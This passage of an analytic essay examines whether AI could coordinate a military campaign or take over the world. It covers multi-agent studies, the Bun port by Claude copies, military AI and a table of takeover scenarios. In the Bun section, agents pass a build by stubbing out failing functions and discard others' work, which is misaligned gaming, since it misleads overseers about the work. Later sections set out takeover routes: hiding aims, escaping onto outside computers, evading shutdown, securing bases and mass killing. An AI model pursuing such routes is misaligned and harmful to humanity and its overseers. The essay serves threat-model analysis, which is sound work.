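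Agents may also use expertise badly. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that self-organising teams fell up to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to average everyone's views, especially in larger teams. According to the study, human teams can match their best member.

The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), tested nine models on six sets of tasks, using either one agent or a team coordinated in one of four ways, for a total of 260 combinations. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. Teams did up to 80.8% better at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another read the news, and 39% to 70% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

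Adding agents usually reduced performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of steps it took. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4 when a coordinating agent checked them. These two factors measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

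For a fair comparison, Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computation as the single agent. This removes one of the main advantages of AI, since a state at war would not limit 50 copies to the computation of one. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) shows that teams can also do well on tasks with closely connected parts. Three agents, each planning routes for some of the robots on a shared floor, avoided collisions in every run and found better routes than a single agent planning for all the robots. On a larger task, six agents were about twice as fast as one. They followed a procedure that corrected each agent's goal to account for the others, so the procedure may have contributed as much to this result as the agents did.

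### Porting Bun

Experiments with two or three agents can't show what happens in a large project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer monitoring the agents, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

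Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in the project's success. But Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, one of Anthropic's products, so the agents' work did go into use.

The agents succeeded partly because Sumner organised them well. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for all the copies to follow, much as an army writes down its doctrine. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During one stage, the 64 copies worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one copy fixed errors, two reviewed the fix and one applied the corrections. Working in groups reduced the number of pairs that had to communicate from a possible 2,016 to at most 96.

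Even with written rules and a trial run, the copies got in each other's way. About two minutes into the first full run, one set aside unfinished work that others were still using, and another discarded changes. Sumner then banned the commands that had caused this. Later, when he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, agents put empty functions in place of those that didn't compile. The computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

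Sumner showed the reviewing copies only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They found serious errors in code that had looked plausible. Copies therefore don't share every mistake, at least when they start from different information. But the finished version still had 19 known new faults, mostly in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. These may reflect a shared blind spot, although the program's tests missed them too.

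Bun is the best evidence here that copies can do in days what a small human team would do in a year. It is weaker evidence that the copies coordinate better than people, because some of the gain came from writing code faster, and a human designed the organisation and fixed it when it failed.

### AI in planning, command and targeting

Military trials have mostly tested how fast AI systems can make plans. In 2025 the US Air Force ran the DASH experiments, in which officers and software worked on simulated air-battle problems. According to Major General Robert Claude, in an early trial the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while officers took about 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. In a later round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were sound, compared with 48% of the officers' plans. The Air Force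 was judging its own programme, and the problems were short, with clear goals. Still, the improvement suggests that software can plan both quickly and soundly.

AI may also reduce how much coordination people have to do. Maven, an American system, combines images and other data to help staff find and choose targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, reported that about 20 people could match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each commander directs five people, 2,000 people need five layers of command and 20 need two. The comparison between the two staffs is rough, since sensors and communications also improved over those two decades.

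In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that an Israeli military AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds checking each one, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system only helped analysts cross-reference information. If +972's account is right, the system removed a bottleneck in intelligence work by weakening human checks. The much faster supply of targets also didn't settle the war, since Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

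In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many. Machine learning makes it easier to predict things such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank. People therefore make more predictions, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do best at tasks such as logistics, with plentiful data and clear goals, and worst at command, where the data are poor and the goals are disputed. They also expected enemies to attack an army's data.

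Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen reached a similar conclusion in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argued that AI systems find patterns in past data, while commanders have to form a plausible explanation of a new situation from very little evidence. Language models have since weakened that argument, because they can interpret an unfamiliar order and draft a plan to carry it out. Nobody has shown that they can do this well in war, though. Zweibelson, who expects advanced AI to overturn strategic thought, would probably regard both arguments as out of date.

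Goldfarb and Lindsay's case is better than Hunter and Bowen's because it doesn't depend on machines staying bad at command. On their account, even a perfect planner needs someone to set its goals. But they were writing about the machine learning of their time, in armies that served human governments. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals would not need a human to decide what mattered, though it would still need accurate data, which its enemies would try to corrupt.

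### From software to combat

The agents that translated Bun had a great advantage over soldiers, because they could check their work against tests with more than a million checks and try again when something failed. A commander often learns whether a plan was good only by carrying it out, can't repeat the battle, and faces an enemy who wants him to misread the result. None of Kim and colleagues' six sets of tasks involved physical machines, so they provide no evidence about how well agents cope with broken vehicles or lost radio contact.

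The finding most likely to carry over is that a team's value depends on how well the task divides into independent parts. Searching 50 areas for hidden guns resembles the financial analysis, since each agent can work alone and a coordinator can combine the results. A combined-arms attack resembles the planning game, because the infantry's next move depends on whether the artillery has done its job. I expect current agents to be much better at the search than at the attack.

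The finding that one agent often beats a team applies less well to armies. In most of these experiments, one agent could do the whole job, so dividing it mainly added messages. An army has to act in many places at once. A single AI system might direct every vehicle while its communications worked, but if they were jammed, it would have to leave decisions to separate copies.

These experiments don't set a limit on how well a superintelligence could coordinate. The agents mostly exchanged written messages, and Kim and colleagues point out that more direct ways of sharing information between models could change their results. A superintelligence might also design a better organisation than researchers have, or notice faults that today's agents miss. But Bun's success doesn't show that thousands of copies could run a war, because the 64 copies did a well-defined job under human supervision, with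 nobody trying to stop them.

Shared blind spots may be the hardest of these weaknesses to remove, because they come from the same copying that makes AI systems quick to train and easy to trust. A superintelligence could use differently trained systems to check one another, but it would then have to coordinate agents with different habits and perhaps different goals, as human armies already must.

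## What would still constrain a perfectly coordinated attacker?

Suppose a superintelligence overcame the weaknesses of today's AI agents and could direct a million machines as one. It would still face physical limits and enemies. In his November 2025 essay, Weisiger takes much the same view of land warfare as Biddle and applies it to a state with artificial general intelligence. He distinguishes making better decisions from making faster ones, and thinks people easily overestimate the military value of both.

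Weisiger writes about governments fighting other governments. Some of his arguments hold for any attacker, but in others he assumes that the attacker fears losing its cities and wants to rule the people it defeats, and an AI acting for itself might do neither.

### Guessing against a random opponent

Weisiger argues that armies at war learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between options at random so that the opponent has no pattern to exploit.

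For example, suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. An attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unguarded route and 20% of the time on a guarded one. If the defender always guards the north, the attacker goes south and succeeds 90% of the time. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker's chance on either route is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

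If the defender chooses at random, with even odds, whether to guard the north or the south, any attacker succeeds 55% of the time, however clever it is. No other split is better for the defender. If it guarded the north 60% of the time, an attacker who noticed would go south and succeed 62% of the time.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also imagines a general who chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private. An AI could in principle calculate how the coin will land if it knew enough about the toss, but it has no way to get that information. Fearon accepts that this protects the plan only until the general sends out the order.

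After that, an attacker with better sensors may see the troops move. If s is the probability that it correctly identifies the guarded route, its chance of success is

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s.

An attacker that can only guess has s = 0.5 and gets 55%. If its sensors are right 80% of the time it gets 76%, and if they are always right it gets 90%. So a superintelligence could gain a lot here from better sensors, but would gain nothing from better reasoning.

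The defender can try to lower s with decoys. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, AI could help the side that is hiding as much as the side searching for it, for instance by inserting false images into a satellite feed. The article predicts that either side's lead will be brief and hard to measure at the time. That is plausible when both sides have similar AI, but a defender with much weaker AI could not rely on its decoys to fool a superintelligence.

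Randomness also hides only which route the defender guards. If the attacker designed a weapon that raised its success on the guarded route from 20% to 80%, it would win 85% of the time against a defender who chose by coin toss. Unpredictability therefore helps most when the defender already has a good chance of stopping an attack on the route it guards.

The value of a 55% chance also depends on what the attacker needs. If attempts are independent, an attacker that can survive failure and try three times has a 91% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.45³), while one that must succeed in five places at once has a 5% chance (0.55⁵). Weisiger's example, the German invasion of France in 1940, was a single large gamble. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but quicker French and British commanders could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have found the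 best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

### Attacking a prepared defence

Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. The limit is physical, because a machine crossing open ground can be seen and hit no matter who is directing it.

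One objection is that armies prepare their defences against weapons they know about, while a superintelligence could design new ones, so the present battlefield is a poor guide to what it could do. Weisiger partly accepts this. He says that swarms of very fast drones, or sensors that made the battlefield transparent, might remove the features of modern war that make attacks so difficult. Biddle accepted that his own theory would fail under a similar condition. But Weisiger argues that rivals would find countermeasures, as both armies have in Ukraine.

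But Ukraine and Russia have had years to adapt, and neither has had a large technological lead over the other. As Katzke and Futerman argued about the dominance view, the speed of the change matters. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the same point about nuclear weapons in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Weisiger's answer is convincing if the advantage grows over ten years, but much less so if it appears in a few months.

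Fearon also argues that better surveillance and targeting should help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory while defenders can stay put. The evidence from Ukraine supports him so far. But his argument applies to an attacker that wants territory, and a superintelligence might be content to destroy power stations and headquarters from a distance.

The advantage of defence could work in an AI's favour. Weisiger expects that well-supplied positions defended with advanced AI will become even harder to attack. If an AI had already gained control of some data centres, power plants and factories, it might only need to hold them, while the humans trying to shut it down would have to attack across open ground.

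In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) expects advanced AI to overturn strategic thought because people invented every existing theory of war. Fearon warns that if we imagine a superintelligence could do anything, there is nothing useful left to discuss, so he looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. Zweibelson's point is a good reason to be unsure about forecasts of this kind, but it isn't evidence that any particular obstacle would disappear. An AI with a new theory of war would still need energy and materials.

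### Replacing what the enemy destroys

Armies with modern firepower destroy equipment quickly, and they concentrate on whatever gives their enemy an advantage. Weisiger concludes that an army using AI would have to replace its most important machines constantly, and that its factories would limit what it could do.

To see how, let P be the number of machines the factories deliver each day and d the fraction of the force that the enemy destroys each day. The force stops growing when losses equal deliveries, at a size of

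N = P / d.

A force that gains 10,000 new drones a day and loses 10% of its drones daily settles at 100,000. Better coordination could halve the loss rate, which would double the force to 200,000. But if the factories stopped while the loss rate stayed at 10%, half of the drones would be gone in about a week.

Fearon adds that a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone has built the factories and made thousands of small decisions that people will disagree about. A perfectly coordinated attacker with its own machines would avoid these disagreements, but it would still need materials, energy and time.

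How long an attacker would need to build its weapons is disputed. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, even without progress in robotics. The paper examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, and another 21% or 22% on administration, sales and legal work. Most of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for building and launching the rockets.

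These figures don't add up to Pimpale's tenfold cost reduction. If research and administration became free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that parts could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But he hasn't shown that this is true of most parts, and AI can't eliminate the energy needed to smelt aluminium.

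A large military build-up also gives rivals time to act. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack data centres and chip factories if it expected its nuclear weapons to be made useless by a rival's AI project. Winter-Levy points out that other states would see new missile defences or an ocean full of sensors, but might not notice an AI that was better at analysing data its owner already had. A superintelligence would therefore find it easier to hide a lead in intelligence analysis than a lead in production.

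### Nuclear retaliation

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. Weisiger thinks this will continue to protect the vital interests of nuclear-armed states because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage.

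Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons limit the value of other advantages. Its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy those cities without defeating the army first. Even if AI made one country vastly richer and better armed, its cities would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack.

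To remove that threat, an attacker has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it has a probability p of destroying each of n submarines, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying them all is

pⁿ.

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. If the chance for each is 99%, this rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

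The assumption of independence may be wrong, because a breakthrough in detection could reveal every submarine at once. The attacker's chance of success would then depend mainly on whether the new method worked. Fearon argues that this would be very hard to know, since nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

Pimpale thinks cheap hardware could solve much of the problem of finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers might find one at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. He expects the same satellites to find launchers on the roads. Winter-Levy is more sceptical, because the oceans are vast, noisy and opaque to radar, underwater drones have limited endurance, and defenders can play recordings of submarines to confuse the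 search. The US Navy did become quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time, between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are fairly simple devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Weisiger says an AI has no reliable way to get past an air gap, the separation of a system from outside networks. But Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is thought to have crossed one on a USB drive, so the protection depends on the people who carry things across the gap.

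A country's forces might retaliate even if its leaders could not give orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch a nuclear response if an attack killed its leaders. Other states could build similar systems if they feared an AI attack, though Goldstein and Salib warn that this would make an accidental launch more likely.

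Finally, the attacker could try to shoot down the surviving missiles. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which makes defence uneconomical, then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. But according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth when it launched. At $100,000 each, those would cost more than $160 million, which would be affordable only if missiles cost far more than Pimpale's $1 million or a first strike had left very few to stop. A country could also deliver nuclear weapons by torpedo or smuggle them in.

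### What would make nuclear deterrence fail

Deterrence fails against an attacker that fears retaliation only if the attacker can find almost all of its rival's weapons, destroy them or cut them off before anyone fires them, and stop whatever is left, including bombs that don't arrive by missile. The attacker must also develop these abilities before its rival can respond, and trust a plan it has never tested.

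Disarming a country with a large arsenal and advanced AI of its own seems unlikely. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches that conclusion about China, which has fewer warheads than Russia but could use its AI to keep up. The paper predicts that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would fall behind until a leading state could disarm them or they collapsed politically. This is speculative, but it suggests that nuclear weapons would mainly give countries time, which would be much more useful to some than to others.

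Deterrence also assumes that the attacker can't tolerate the damage. Even humans disagree about how much damage is intolerable, and the question is political. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars who think it pointless to destroy 90% of an enemy's weapons, because the rest would still be devastating, and officials who see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

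An AI might accept far more damage than either group. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that a superintelligence could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, because it could restore itself from surviving copies and rebuild. The post's author replied that an agent like this, which cares mostly about the distant future, would be willing to attack with a much smaller military lead. Scruples about using nuclear weapons, which Pimpale lists among the obstacles to a first strike, might not restrain it either.

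This is a serious objection to Weisiger's argument, but it depends on the AI being able to rebuild. Copies of a program are useless without chips, electricity and machines to maintain the hardware. As long as humans ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, a nuclear war could destroy an AI's means of survival along with ours. The threat of retaliation could then deter the AI for the same reason it deters a government, even if the AI cared nothing about human lives. This deterrent would weaken as machines took over the work.

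The victim also has to know whom to retaliate against. If a hostile AI ran in data centres spread across many countries, including the victim's own, there might be no obvious target. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that needs no target: a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. This would endanger every country that depends on harvests, but might not deter an AI that no longer depended on people.

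### Controlling people after a victory

Finally, Weisiger argues that military victory does not bring political control. He doubts that any message could make people act against their core interests, so AI propaganda might not help. A conquered population might resist even harder if it believed that the messages it saw came from the victor's AI. He thinks that even a state with a nuclear monopoly would struggle to get its way in ordinary disputes, because nuclear powers have often done badly against countries without nuclear weapons.

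These arguments work well for a government that wants a friendly regime and an obedient population. An AI that wanted only land, energy and raw materials would not need people's loyalty, any more than a mining company needs the loyalty of the birds in a forest it clears. It would not have to win elections, build courts or persuade anyone that its rule was legitimate.

A perfectly coordinated attacker would still have to deal with people who cut power lines or burn down factories, and it would need human workers until machines could replace them. Killing everyone would not be a simple solution. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that it would be much harder than people suppose. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an AI would not need to hurry,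 because once humans had lost control it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That may be true once the AI has won, but before then a slow plan would give people time to notice and fight back.

### Acting before any fighting starts

All of Weisiger's constraints are weaker if the AI gets what it wants without a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state with a large lead in AI might demand one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war, while persuading the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear threats are already of little use in conflicts that don't endanger a state's survival, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't endanger America's. The danger for the stronger side is that it can't know in advance which demand will provoke a war.

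Persuasion may have limits too. According to the post, leaders would probably resist manipulation if they had their own AI advisers, since the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. This works only if the advisers are trustworthy. They would offer little protection if they were copies of the manipulating AI or shared its blind spots.

An AI might not have to persuade anyone to act against their interests. Cortés relied on people who had their own reasons for helping him, and companies and governments could likewise give an AI more and more control because it was cheaper than human staff, or because they feared that competitors would do so first. People would then build and protect its data centres and factories. Production would no longer be much of an obstacle, and a government would have no attack to retaliate against.

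The main constraint on this path is that people could change their minds while they still controlled the electricity and the weapons. Fearon considers an extreme version, in which an AI learns to brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and says he is not sure what anyone could do about it. He thinks such powers are unlikely. But an AI would not need them if people gave up control voluntarily and later found that they could not take it back.

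## Do AI takeover scenarios rely on one weapon or on a campaign?

People who think AI could take over the world disagree about how it would do so. Some describe a sudden attack that leaves no time to respond. Others describe a campaign in which AI systems spend years gathering money, factories and human allies, and a few describe a loss of control without any fighting. The history of war counts against relying on one weapon, so it weakens only the scenarios that do.

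The takeover scenarios all assume AI much more capable than today's. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The scenarios assume most of these abilities and differ in how the AI uses them.

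### Killing everyone at once

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI first takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes strongly superintelligent. Then, as Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises the chapter, it plans how to achieve its long-term goals and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom suggests that this phase might begin with a strike that kills humanity, using a weapon the AI has secretly developed and spread. But he also says that the AI might gain power through politics, financial markets or hacking, and his conclusion does not depend on any particular method.

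Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a starker version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, an AI designs a microscopic agent, gets unwitting people to help make it, lets it spread unnoticed and kills everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound, because a superintelligence would presumably think of something better than he can. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise predicts that a superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed, and that anything it did openly would probably be meant to distract people or cause chaos.

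A blow of this kind needs few factories beforehand. It needs secrecy above all, because people could still switch off the computers if they discovered the plan in time. The weapon also has to work the first time, without a rehearsal, on people living in very different places. The scenario therefore depends on whether an AI could design such a weapon with very few experiments, which nobody can settle yet. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could, while sceptics think biology and engineering are too unpredictable.

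The AI would also have to survive after winning, without the people who keep its power stations and data centres running. Yudkowsky argues that the same technology could build new machinery without human workers. His AI therefore needs to invent both a weapon and a replacement for the human economy, and the replacement looks much harder.

### A state with a wonder weapon

Other writers imagine a government that controls a superintelligence and uses it against its rivals. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up so much that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The leading state uses its lead to build weapons, and within a few years every other military is hopelessly outclassed. Amadori and colleagues quote his predictions of superhuman hacking,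 billions of drones, and robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He expects the United States to then offer China a deal. If China accepted limits on the technology, the United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

This scenario depends mostly on production, though people often focus on the wonder weapon. A state that makes thousands of interceptors for every missile has won much as the United States did against Japan, by outbuilding its enemy, only faster. The plan therefore needs enormous numbers of factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them. It also needs a government, a workforce and armed forces that stay loyal to the project.

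Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage, but they think rivals would sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" as one of the five problems. One of their examples is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. Another of the five is a gradual shift in national power. There they observe that technological breakthroughs have rarely produced a weapon with an immediate, decisive effect, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than getting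 it first. This agrees with Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes. A project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide. And if rivals have a real chance of winning, the state can't count on victory. Katzke and Futerman add that developers would be most likely to lose control of their AI during the very rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires.

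*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that the delay between a discovery and a working weapon gives rivals time to look for a countermeasure, which is usually easier than achieving dominance. Its example is the atomic bomb, which was first exploded in July 1945, although scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The example only partly supports the argument, because nobody found a defence against the bomb. The Soviet Union responded by building its own, which took four more years.

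### Campaigns

The clearest campaign scenario is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large amounts of philanthropic money towards AI safety. He sets aside superintelligence and supposes that AI can only do what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer. Because training such a model would take far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research that lets each computer run more copies.

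At first, Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave while companies put them to work throughout the economy. Their main problem is that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and build factories. They might get people to rent it for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or fake a company's records so that its servers seem to be doing ordinary work. A government might also make a deal with them. From there, they buy more property, develop weapons and become dangerous enough that nobody wants to attack them, as many small countries are today. Finally, AIs around the world join in, including those that people rely on for defence.

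Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but notes that revolutions have them too and still move quickly from peace to fighting once people see a chance of success. He also thinks that having AI spread across many governments and companies won't create a balance of power if the AIs side with one another against humans. This relies on his stated assumption that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason". Wu argues that AIs with different goals might instead resist one another, and that an AI could well prefer a deal with humans to rule by a rival AI.

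Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI hides its aims from its developers, copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and recruits helpers, many of whom don't know whom they are working for. It secretly causes a disease, and people then give it more computers and robots because they need its help with treatments. It becomes intelligent enough to do without people only later. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration and don't claim to know what a real superintelligence would do.

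Yudkowsky's two scenarios differ largely because the AI in the book starts out weaker. It can't design a perfect weapon right away, so it has to gather resources and put up with setbacks. The same is true of Karnofsky's AIs, which are no smarter than people.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes very capable AIs that still rely on a campaign. Researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their best model is working against them, but a committee narrowly votes to keep using it. The model designs a successor that is loyal to the model, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. The United States and China build huge robot economies because they fear each other, and their AIs secretly agree to cooperate. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need humans, they kill most of them with biological weapons. In an alternative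 ending, the committee votes to slow down and humans keep control.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI without a war or a plot. They argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each step in replacing people with AI may look sensible to whoever takes it, but it leaves institutions with less reason to serve people, and people with less power to object. For example, a state that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

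The table sets out what each scenario needs and where it would most likely fail.

| Scenario | How control changes hands | Factories | People | Secrecy | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Hidden preparation, then open action, perhaps a strike | Few before the strike | Programmers who trust the AI | Essential until it acts | Discovery during preparation |
| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | One agent kills everyone at once | Few before, a whole new economy after | A few unwitting helpers | Essential throughout | An untested weapon must work first time |
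| Aschenbrenner | A state outbuilds and disarms its rivals | Enormous numbers | Loyal government, workers and forces | Very hard to keep | Rivals act during the build-up |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A state gets sole control of superintelligence | Data centres and chip plants | A government that controls its AI | Very hard to keep | Sabotage |
| Mitre and Predd | A cyberattack prevents retaliation | Few | Institutions able to use the lead | Essential until the attack | Weapons that the attack misses |
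| Karnofsky | AIs outnumber people and build a safe base | Many, growing over time | Many allies, willing or not | Essential until the base is safe | Early shutdown, or AIs that don't cooperate |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An escaped AI makes people depend on it | Built first by people, later by robots | Many helpers, mostly unwitting | Essential until people depend on it | Discovery of the escaped copies |
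| *AI 2027* | Trusted AIs come to run the economy and the armies | Enormous, built willingly by governments | Officials who trust the AIs | Only about the AIs' aims | Leaders who heed the warning |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions stop needing people | Built willingly | Ordinary choices by almost everyone | None | A joint decision to keep human control |

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American that his team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation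 as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Pathogens were harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to hunt down the survivors. The team could not say whether pathogens were a likely extinction threat, but could not rule them out.

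The third method came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a true extinction threat" but thought it unclear what AI would contribute. They also accepted that a capable attacker would probably combine several methods, so each would need to do less.

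In all three cases, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of these. Even a weapon that killed almost everyone would therefore have to be part of a campaign.

The main objection is that an AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The group concludes that taking control is much easier than causing extinction.

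The conclusion is right, but the example leaves out the German army. By the time of the bombing, German paratroopers had landed deep inside the country and tanks had reached Rotterdam, so the Dutch commanders surrendered to an invasion as well as an air raid. An AI that could only bomb a city might not force a surrender.

The group also objects that a superintelligence need not restrict itself to three methods humans have thought of. One reader of its article replied that an AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. That is a fair request, but failing to think of a fourth method is weak evidence that none exists. The group makes a stronger point about labour. RAND assumed that spreading a pathogen would take human help or capable robots, and the group replies that an AI could hire people, perhaps with stolen money.

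Another reader defended RAND, arguing that it had deliberately asked a narrow question. The study answers that question carefully, and its finding that extinction would be very hard is credible for the methods it examined. But it provides little evidence about the risk of takeover, since humans are defeated long before extinction in most of the campaign scenarios.

### Multiplying the steps

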